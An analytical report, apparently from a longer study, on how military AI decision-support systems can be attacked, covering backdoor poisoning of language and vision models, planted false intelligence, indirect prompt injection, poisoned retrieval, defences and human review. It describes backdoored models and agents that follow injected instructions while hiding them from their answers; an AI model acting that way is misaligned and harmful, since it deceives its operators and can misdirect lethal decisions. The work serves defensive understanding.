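Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers corrupted the training data of software that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The predicted dose changed for 75 percent of patients, by an average of 93 percent. Developers will usually notice damage on this scale because they test the finished model on labelled examples held back from training.

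A targeted error is harder to detect from a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a recognition model labels 95 percent of its test images correctly, and 1 percent of those images show one type of launcher. If poisoning causes the model to miss all of those launchers, its overall score falls only to about 94 percent. A separate score for each type of vehicle would reveal the problem.

Even separate scores will not reveal a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears. If a model recognises launchers perfectly unless they carry a certain mark, and no test image shows that mark, it scores as well as a clean model. A larger test set doesn't help unless it happens to include the trigger.

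### When the poison gets in

A language model is first pre-trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it copied automatically from public websites. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers commercial models, which ExecutiveGov notes are trained partly on public text. Anyone can put a document on the web, though it will be a tiny part of the training text.

Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, which for a military system may include intelligence reports or labelled drone footage. Each example has more influence at this stage, but outsiders have much more trouble reaching the data. Developers who start from a downloaded open model also inherit any corruption hidden in it.

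Recognition models also need retraining as equipment and seasons change, and some of the new pictures will show ground that the enemy controls. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, suggests that an opponent could put marks on vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to film. The attack in the study also changes the image labels, which the defender's own analysts normally write, so the opponent would have to corrupt the labelling as well or fool the analysts with decoys. Defense Daily's *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity Is Top Priority* warns that retraining on weeks or months of unchecked data could also leave a model inaccurate for a long time.

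### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe because an attacker seemed to need so much of it. For example, 0.1% of 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

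Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase came before a run of random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

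The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and the poisoned models exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large, but the results were much the same.

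Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are much larger, so ExecutiveGov's summary that 250 documents can create a backdoor in a language model of any size goes further than the evidence. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

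Gibberish is also an easy goal, because any nonsense counts as success and the model has to recognise only one fixed phrase. If an opponent wanted its missile launchers to rank below less important targets in an AI-DSS, the model would have to recognise launchers in reports worded in many different ways, lower their rank without making the change obvious, and give a believable reason each time. The study does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to do this, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the result makes backdoors that secretly send out data more plausible, but that it does not prove so few documents would be enough.

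### What it takes to plant an action

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that would be more useful to an attacker, meant to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They first trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoning only this stage, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

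With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the largest model produced the command for 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and for 10.5 percent when it was an odd string of characters. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's reliability, because a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

That 0.1 percent corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the odd string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent for the fully poisoned model from the same starting conditions. The two studies used different triggers, models and measures, so 2,000 is not a general ratio. Still, planting an action seems to take far more poisoned documents than planting gibberish, and this action was a single fixed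 command. Hu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a behaviour that adapts to the situation could be planted as durably.

The poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 and 58.3 percent on general tests, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor. The attack was also more effective in larger models. With the file-path trigger, it worked on 13.1 percent of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7 percent in the largest. The backdoor hardly showed after pre-training and emerged only when fine-tuning on clean data taught the model the format in which the backdoor would work. An army could therefore test a downloaded model, find nothing, and then bring out the backdoor by adapting the model to its own use.

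Whether a backdoor survives clean training probably depends on which behaviours that training covers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 2 percent, or about 90, of the examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests. The resulting backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time, but later training on clean human preferences deactivated it. Similar preference training left the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents almost untouched. A likely reason is that the preference data covered harmful requests, the behaviour the 90 examples had corrupted, but had little to do with running commands.

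Fine-tuning experiments differ widely on how much poisoned data an attack needs. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter agent, using 161 training runs with varying amounts of poisoned and clean data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) is the closest of these experiments to a corrupted recommendation. It trained models to recommend one chosen company whenever a user asked about a general topic. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 82 to 93 percent of the time on three models, though always recommending the same company is much simpler than favouring a bad plan in a changing battle.

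### Clean data that activates the poison

Adding plenty of clean data to a doubtful batch can make it less safe, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never did so for anyone else.

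Their explanation is that two features always occur together in the poisoned examples: the task of continuing a list, and the name Michael. With nothing to separate them, training links German to the task, which plays no part in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model:

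L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here L is the strength of the hidden behaviour when the trigger appears, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

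The effect also appeared in a small image classifier for handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch made the model misread other digits as 7 only 9.8 percent of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

A defence ministry's trial model, trained only on a contractor's batch, could therefore look harmless, and the ministry's own clean data could then activate the backdoor. The evidence so far comes from two small language models and the digit classifier, and the researchers designed the poison in every case.

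### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Recognition models were harder to poison in the one test covered here that used military vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small colourful patch to some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". With 20 percent of the images poisoned, the patch fooled a recent detector at most 10 percent of the time.

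At 40 percent, the best result was 52 percent, on an older detector. That detector's accuracy score on clean images fell from 94 to about 72, which a developer would probably notice. In many cases, the poisoned detectors mistook unmarked vehicles for trucks as frequently as marked ones, so some of the apparent success came from general misclassification rather than the marking.

The small dataset may explain part of the difficulty, but the attack's inventors had succeeded only 48.5 percent of the time even after poisoning 30 percent of COCO, a far larger public dataset. Other attacks need less poisoned data. *CIS-BA* (2025) used pairs of objects in a scene as the trigger and reports that its attack remained effective when more than 0.9 percent of the data was poisoned. The TNO figures therefore describe one attack on one small dataset and do not establish a minimum poisoning rate for all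 attacks.

### Routes into a defence system

The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) warns that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, such as training data around 2017 and model weights more recently. An attacker can target whichever component gets less attention.

The best-documented way to corrupt a model is through public training data. Hershkovitz describes 2023 research from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich showing that an attacker could replace 0.01 percent of a large web dataset for about $60. Such datasets are often lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. The researchers also estimated that an attacker could get false edits into at least 6.5 percent of the English Wikipedia articles in a training copy. Those edits would remain in the copy after moderators had corrected the live site.

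A campaign to poison AI training data may already be under way. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network, a group of more than 180 Russian-linked fake news sites that has over 1,900 links in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The primer treats this as successful poisoning. There is strong evidence that the network placed the material, and ExecutiveGov reports that popular chatbots cite its sites. But a chatbot that cites a page may have looked it up, so the citations do not show that the material changed any model's training.

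Contractors and labelling services are closer to military data. Small Wars Journal (2026) compares poisoning to the methods of Sandworm, the Russian hacking group that attacked Ukraine's power grid, and names annotation services and compromised model repositories as possible routes for it. The comparison is an analogy, without a known case. Hershkovitz cites research in which 25 to 35 percent of responses on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks looked suspicious or unreliable. Most of those workers may have been careless, so the figure is better evidence of weak quality control than of sabotage.

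An attacker can upload a complete altered model to a shared repository. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, the altered model had almost the same name as a trusted one. An insider could reach classified data directly and would need to change only a few examples, but Hershkovitz gives no documented military case. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) calls for covert US operations against adversaries' training data.

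The military examples in the INSS primer are all hypothetical. They include enemy vehicles that a drone system has learned to label as civilian trucks, and a hostile ship that passes as friendly because of a painted symbol. The primer's four main case studies are civilian: the warfarin experiment, the 2023 dataset research, the Pravda network, and Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that users taught within 16 hours to post racist messages. Hershkovitz also mentions the experiment in which stickers made a model misread a stop sign. Nobody had poisoned that model, so the experiment is evidence about adversarial examples rather than poisoning. The primer describes attacks on the training stages of language models in use as largely theoretical.

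### Defences and their limits

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, starts with provenance, a record of where each item of data came from and who changed it. It recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and digital signatures on the original data and every revision. A hash can stop the $60 attack because the replacement file no longer matches the code. But a signature only shows that nobody has changed a file since a particular person signed it, so a mislabeled photograph of a decoy can still have a valid signature. The agencies also suggest that suppliers certify their data and models as free of known compromised data, but this doesn't cover compromises that nobody has discovered.

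Filtering looks for suspicious items before training. The TNO team's filter learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images, then flags any image with areas it rebuilds badly. Given one poisoned and one clean image from the military dataset, it would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. That may still produce many false alarms when few images are poisoned. For example, if a filter catches 90 percent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, it would flag 18 poisoned images and 998 clean ones in a set of 10,000 with 20 poisoned. Discarding every flagged image could also remove the few existing pictures of a new enemy vehicle. Poisoned text can be even harder to detect, since Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose and Clarke and colleagues' was lists of numbers.

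If poisoned data gets through, defenders can search the finished model for a trigger. One method has the model generate random text, which may include some of the poisoned data it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead examined the model's internal numbers without running it. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker trained the model to evade the search, traces of the trigger remained, but it no longer came first in the overall ranking. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which follows years of work for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, recommends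 several overlapping defences and says that detection and repair still need more research.

Comparing models can make a weak clue easier to notice. In the Harry Potter test, the one relevant sample stood out once researchers compared the suspect model's response with another model's, although it revealed only the general subject of the trigger. An armed force could also run two separately trained models on the same intelligence and investigate when they disagree. The models would have to be independent, but two companies' models may have learned from the same poisoned web pages, and two detectors may be built from the same public model. Even with independent models, the comparison will give no warning until the trigger appears, which may be during the attack.

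### What a poisoner still needs

The attacker must gain access before the developers finalize the training data, and may have to wait years for any benefit. The attacker needs surprisingly little knowledge of the model. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design or later training and could only add documents to the pre-training text. To affect a particular AI-DSS, though, the attacker must also guess which model its builders will choose.

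An attacker has to get the poison into the training data and then get the trigger to the finished model. A painted mark used as a trigger is subject to the same limits of height and angle as any other pattern. A text trigger may be easier to deliver if it is a term that already appears in the defender's reports. It could also do more damage in an AI-DSS, because a language model that summarises the combined sensor data can distort evidence from every sensor, while a backdoor in one vision model affects only what that model detects.

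The weakest point of a poisoning attack is confirming that the backdoor works. The attacker can test a public model but can rarely see whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning on a classified network, and testing the trigger there may expose it. Replacing the model can also undo years of preparation. President Trump's order to stop using Claude, issued for reasons unrelated to poisoning, would have removed any Claude-specific backdoor from Maven. This uncertainty matters less to someone who spends $60 on the chance of a future benefit than to a commander whose plan depends on the backdoor working. Drones give the attacker a better chance to check, because a captured one may contain a working copy of the model. The attacker can test the trigger on that copy, and the results should apply until the next software update.

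## How can planted information mislead a system while it is running?

An opponent who did not poison a model during training can still mislead it in use by planting false information in the material it receives, such as reports, pictures, radio intercepts and position signals. The model then works as its developers intended but produces a false conclusion because its inputs are false. Replacing the model would not help, because the new one would receive the same material.

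A wrong record can mislead a system even when no enemy planted it. According to *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026), a preliminary military investigation traced the strike on the girls' school in Minab to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that wrongly listed the school as a military facility. The entry had been wrong for at least a decade. Santoro argues that a person consulting the database would have made the same mistake.

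### What an opponent can plant

Generative AI can produce forged documents and images in minutes. The Cipher Brief's *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future* reports that AI-made pictures of a burning American aircraft carrier were spreading within hours of the first strikes on Iran in February 2026 and went on to receive millions of views. It also reports that the Pentagon responded to manipulated satellite imagery. These forgeries targeted public opinion, but an AI-DSS that collects social media posts could take in the same pictures.

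Hashes and digital signatures do little to stop planted information from misleading a system. "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true," said Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who worked in intelligence and cyber operations, in SC Media's *'The Flip'*.

A single forgery can also outweigh many accurate reports. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* describes a late-2025 exercise in which experienced planners received accurate situation reports along with a fabricated news video. The planners repeatedly followed the video and ordered military action based on it. The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the video and sells deepfake detection software, so the result needs independent confirmation.

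An adversary can also transmit false positions. Merchant ships and airliners broadcast their identity and location by radio, and the standard messages carry no proof of who sent them. A receiver can therefore log a ship where there is only open water. Commercial tracking services collect and sell these broadcasts, so one false position may reach an AI-DSS through several suppliers and look like several sightings. Radar or a satellite photograph could expose the error, but only if it covers that stretch of water at the right time.

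Staged radio traffic works because an intercept proves only that someone transmitted. After the fake call near Pokrovsk, Maurin's side staged its own calls to pretend it held ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere. Software that transcribes intercepts and puts them on a map might also treat such calls as genuine.

An opponent can also bury true reports under irrelevant ones, even if no single item fools anyone. O'Brien cited a count by Cyabra, a firm she advises, of 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran. Suppose 100 relevant reports arrive each day, and a filter passes 90 of them to analysts along with 2 percent of the irrelevant items. With 1,000 irrelevant items, analysts read 110 reports, 90 of them relevant. With 50,000, the filter is just as accurate, but analysts read 1,090 reports and only about 8 percent are relevant.

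### More data, more ways in

In *The Data Is the Target*, a November 2026 Lawfare article reposted by Homeland Security News Wire, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco argue that AI-DSS generally work better with more data, which gives armed forces a reason to combine their own sensor and intelligence data with commercial and public information. Each added source also gives an opponent another place to plant false information. Bresnick and Probasco expect enemies to attack the data as well as bases, ships and tanks, and they note that enemies can use AI to forge images and documents.

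Social media and AI models have both proved useful in military operations. In Kabul in 2014, O'Brien used a Twitter feed to identify the vehicle and intersection involved in an explosion near her base and get early casualty estimates while official channels still had nothing. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, credited AI models, along with intelligence and cyber support, in the April 2026 rescue of an F-15 pilot behind the front line. РБК-Україна's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*, a Ukrainian summary of a Defense One report, adds that Bradley worries about hostile AI agents that could quietly alter intelligence databases from inside. Integrity checks can help against that kind of tampering, but not against a report that was false when it arrived.

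There is less evidence for the second half of the argument. Bresnick and Probasco's example of the risk is the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the chatbot made up its conclusion after drawing on classified and open sources. The case shows an error in a system that combined the two kinds of sources, but it doesn't show that combining them caused the error.

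Extra data can also make a system harder to deceive, because a new source may contradict false information from an old one. A radar that the enemy cannot influence adds this kind of check. A public feed that anyone can post to does too, but it also gives the enemy another way to plant false information. Bresnick and Probasco are therefore right about sources an opponent can write to, but adding sources is not dangerous in itself. Much depends on how the software counts reports that agree.

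### Three reports or one

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine evidence. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the reports = odds before × multiplier for each independent report

The multiplier is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an AI-DSS is assessing whether a missile launcher is hidden in a wood. Before any reports arrive, the odds are 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5 percent. Three reports then mention a launcher, and each is four times as likely if the launcher is there as if it is not.

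| What the three reports really are | Odds of a launcher | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 1/20 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 3.2 | about 76% |
| One source, repeated three times | 1/20 × 4 = 0.2 | about 17% |
| One planted source that carries no information | 1/20 × 1 = 0.05 | about 5% |

The same three reports can therefore justify a probability anywhere from 5 to 76 percent, depending on where they came from. Suppose a news story includes a villager's post, and an allied agency's summary then cites the story. Software that treats these as three independent sources multiplies the odds by 4 three times instead of once. If the villager's post is a plant, the probability should stay at 5 percent, where it was before any report arrived.

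Reports are often only partly dependent. If the second and third each add half as much independent evidence as the first, on a logarithmic scale, the combined multiplier is 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, and the probability is 44 percent. Analysts rarely know the overlap this precisely, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming there is none.

Suspicion also belongs in the calculation. Say a genuine source reports a launcher 80 percent of the time when one is there and 20 percent of the time when none is, while a planted source always reports one. If there is a 10 percent chance that the source is a plant, the multiplier falls from 4 to

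(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 2.9

and a single report raises the probability to 13 percent, not 17. At a 50 percent chance of planting, the figure is 7 percent. An opponent who plants reports mainly in places where the launcher is absent makes things worse, because a planted report is then evidence against a launcher.

The rule also shows how accurate evidence can cancel out a false report. If a planted report leads the software to multiply the odds by 4, a satellite pass that finds nothing can reverse the error. When that result is four times as likely if the wood is empty as if it is occupied, the software multiplies the odds by one quarter, and they return to 1 to 20. This works only if the software records searches that find nothing, and a system built to collect detections may not.

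A person who double-checks the result may not be an independent source either. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems increasingly use the same public reference works, so both can rely on the same corrupted information. An analyst who confirms a machine's claim on the website it came from has no more evidence that the claim is true.

### The sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The practice of misleading automated battlefield surveillance is older than machine learning. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese trucks carried supplies through the jungles of Laos, and US commanders could not send large numbers of ground troops into the officially neutral country to stop them. *The War against Trucks*, the US Air Force's official history, describes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's original plan as a manned barrier between the two Vietnams, with electronic sensors and computers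 to detect movement. Igloo White, the system that began operating in Laos in late 1967, relied on the sensors and computers.

In Igloo White, aircraft dropped sensors along the trail, other aircraft circled overhead to relay the signals, and a surveillance centre received the data (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Igloo White*). The Air Force eventually dropped about 20,000 sensors (Correll, *Igloo White*). The system was an early relative of today's AI-DSS, with remote sensors feeding computers that pointed to targets most of the staff would never see.

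Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, call the project "at best, mildly successful, and easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". Seismic sensors can be spoofed because they measure shaking ground, and anything that shakes the ground as a truck does can pass for one. Several sensors along one stretch of road offer little protection, since they all pick up the same disturbance. In the earlier calculation, their readings would count as closer to one report than to several.

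The North Vietnamese could also see from the trail whether bombs fell where there were no trucks, an advantage most modern deceivers lack. The case is good evidence that people on the ground can mislead such a system cheaply, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because Barrett-Taylor and Wilde don't say how often the spoofing worked. The official history's foreword warns that methods which succeed brilliantly in tests may fail in combat.

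### When a language model obeys what it reads

Unlike a seismic sensor, which can only be wrong about what is there, a language model that reads reports for an AI-DSS can also follow instructions contained in them. This is called indirect prompt injection. It arises because the model receives the developer's rules, the officer's question and the captured document as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next.

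Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could act as a command to a database. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally firm boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that current defences try to impose one on a technology that inherently has none. It instead treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that outsiders can trick into using its authority for them. CyberScoop reports that the agency thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

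OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that scams exploit human inattention, while prompt injection exploits a weakness built into the model. That is a fair description of the cause, but on both views, the policy for someone deciding what to connect to a model is to assume that some attacks will get through.

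*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and kept the attack out of its final answer. In one, an assistant sorting email marked an urgent message as read and left it out of the summary. If an AI-DSS left an intelligence report out of a briefing in this way, the officer would see nothing in the briefing to question.

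Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on long computer tasks with a fixed set of attacks, planting instructions in files, program output and other places the models would read. On average, 19.6 percent of the attacks succeeded, and no model's explicit refusal rate exceeded 1 percent. Attacks succeeded in 26 percent of runs with GPT-5, compared with 8 percent with the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 still finished the user's task in 94 percent of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

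The two success rates measure different things. The contest counted every failed attempt by every participant, and its attackers usually had to hide what they had done. Both studies also tested models that are now at least a generation old. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. Newer models seem to be improving, but INFUSE gives little reason to expect that models will resist these attacks simply because they are more capable.

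Results also depend on the setting and on how many tries the attacker gets. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as summarised by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. In a system that operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1 percent. If the attempts had been independent, the chance without safeguards would have passed 98 percent by the 20th. Repeated attacks evidently keep failing in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so an average success rate can be badly wrong for a particular system.

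### Poisoned retrieval

An attacker can also mislead a language model without giving it any instruction. Many systems answer questions by retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for the passages closest in meaning to the question and the model writes its answer from them. This keeps answers current without retraining, but a false passage can corrupt an answer if the search returns it and the model relies on it. *RAGuard* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, assumes an attacker who can add documents to the store but cannot change the model, the questions or the developer's instructions.

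Very little false material may be enough to mislead a system. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which five planted passages per question changed the answer more than 90 percent of the time, and later ones that needed only one passage. Unlike the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor during training, these passages affect only the questions they target, take effect as soon as they enter the document store, and stop working once they are deleted.

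Researchers have reported nearly perfect results for filters that screen retrieved passages. But Kumar and Sahaym found that in at least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they examined, each planted passage contained the exact question it targeted, which made it easy to spot. When they removed the question from the original attack's passages and changed nothing else, the search still returned 93 percent of the passages, but one filter's miss rate rose from 19 to 76 percent. When they evened out the length of planted passages in a medical collection, the miss rate of one part of another filter rose from zero to 83 percent.

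Twelve of the 21 evaluations also left out how many genuine documents the filter would block at its intended setting. A filter can catch every planted passage by blocking everything, and an aggressive one may discard an intelligence service's only report of a new enemy unit. Kumar and Sahaym report that their own filter let through nearly 98 percent of the planted passages once the attacker knew how it worked.

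### From office software to classified networks

Nobody has published such tests on a classified AI-DSS, so any estimate has to start from the models that public and classified systems share. Claude ran on classified US networks before the contract dispute, and the Pentagon has since pointed to partnerships with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. An opponent can study the public version of a commercial model and may find weaknesses that the military version also has.

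The surrounding software differs, and INFUSE suggests that this matters a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models inside two commercial coding tools, only 22 percent worked again. This is somewhat reassuring for a defender whose software the enemy has never seen, but the attacks were carried over unchanged, and an attacker who knew the new software could adapt them.

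A closed network also removes much of the benefit of attacks designed for office systems. Many of the INFUSE attacks steal passwords or send files to an outside computer, which is useless if the network has no route out. An attack that hides a report or lowers a target's priority needs no such route. Contest participants could also see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, watch the model's response and try again, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for an attack in a single exchange. An opponent attacking a classified system would have to write the attack without seeing the conversation, and would probably learn nothing from a failed attempt.

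Attackers may find it easier to get hostile text into an intelligence system than into office software, which mostly processes material from colleagues and customers. Intelligence systems process captured files, intercepted messages and enemy websites because the enemy wrote them. Isolating a system from the internet does not keep this material out if staff bring it in every day. The effects may also reach beyond a single misleading summary. A US Air Force commander told lawmakers that during the Iran conflict, AI tools helped to lower the classification of intelligence quickly so that drone operators could see it. A model used this way influences what information moves between classification levels, although there is no report that anyone has tried to exploit this.

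### Keeping track of where a claim came from

The fusion example suggests that the most useful defence is to record each report's origin and keep that record through every summary and translation. Software can then identify the villager's post, the news story and the allied summary as one claim. Hershkovitz recommends that agencies know where data came from, how it entered the system and how much confidence it deserves. This is difficult in intelligence work because agencies hide the identity of informants even from one another, so two agencies may unknowingly report information from the same person under different code names.

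Software can then weight reports by independence, as in the 44 percent case above. It can also recalculate each recommendation with one origin removed at a time. In the launcher example, removing the villager's post would cut the probability from 76 percent to 5, and an officer who saw both numbers would know that the strike depended on one unknown person. A recommendation that hardly changes when any single origin is removed is much harder to fake. This test can fail if an enemy controls two origins that look unrelated.

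Knowing where information came from does not establish that it is true. A turned informant or a staged radio call supplies a well-written falsehood from a legitimate source, a case that Kumar and Sahaym exclude from their study.

Injected instructions call for a different defence, because the danger lies in how the model reads the text, not only in whether the text is accurate. Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences on tasks chosen because they left agents especially vulnerable. Without protection, 58 percent of the attacks worked. Warning the model against instructions in the material cut this to 14 percent, and labels marking where each piece of content began and ended cut it to about 26 percent. Separate screening models, designed for chat, left it at 44 percent. The warning also made one model noticeably worse at its legitimate work but improved two others, so a defence ministry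 would have to test the warning on the model it uses.

Some researchers try to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. A language model turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, and *ASIDE* (2025) rotates those numbers for anything marked as data. The same word then has a different internal form in an officer's question than in a captured letter. Another design has one model read the untrusted text and pass only fixed fields, such as place, time and vehicle type, to a second model that never sees the original. An instruction hidden in the letter cannot easily fit into the time field. Both designs stop planted instructions but still let through false information, such as a wrong time.

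Assessing sources separately until late in the process limits both problems. If one team or model assesses the satellite images before seeing the radio intercepts, a staged call cannot influence how it interprets a blurred shape. The conclusions are compared only at the end, where any disagreement is visible. This takes longer and can miss weak clues that make sense only together. Armies bought these systems largely to fuse data quickly, so they will be tempted to drop this defence before others.

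### Which of these attacks are practical

Planting information requires less access than any attack that has to reach the model. Anyone can post online, and an army can stage radio calls on its own ground, although planting a false record in a closed database takes an insider or an intrusion. Deceiving a system about the facts also requires little knowledge of its software, since a convincing picture of a launcher works on the same principle whatever program reads it. Prompt injection requires more knowledge because its success varies so much with the model and the software around it.

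Planting false information gets harder with each independent sensor that covers the same place. An opponent might forge a post, a document and a radio call in an afternoon, but would need a physical decoy to produce a matching satellite image. False reports also have to arrive when a decision is due and go undetected until it is made. Flooding a system with irrelevant data depends less on timing and hardly at all on consistency, so it is one of the easier attacks to mount, but also one of the less precise.

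Physical deceptions are easier to confirm than textual ones. A force that stages a call or a false convoy may see how the enemy reacts. Maurin watched soldiers come out to check the trench, and the North Vietnamese could see where the bombs fell. The author of a planted document usually can't see any reaction. An opponent might still plant text because it takes few resources, but would take a serious risk by moving real troops on the assumption that the text had misled the other side's software.

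## Do human reviewers catch a manipulated recommendation?

An opponent who gets a false target into an AI decision-support system still needs a person to approve the strike. Armed forces present this approval as a safeguard, and US policy calls for human judgment over the use of force.

There are good reasons to expect human review to catch manipulated recommendations. A person can recognise a truck covered in zebra stripes and can ask for a second photograph. If the software and a careful reviewer each miss one manipulation in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25.

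However, the reviewer usually sees the software's answer before forming an opinion, so the reviewer's mistakes are not independent of the software's. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. If the reviewer always agrees with the software, the manipulation succeeds one time in five, the same rate as with no reviewer.

Research on adversarial attacks has mostly ignored this question. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors. They searched by keyword and abstract, so they may have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only about 1% of the list.

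### The Chinese ship

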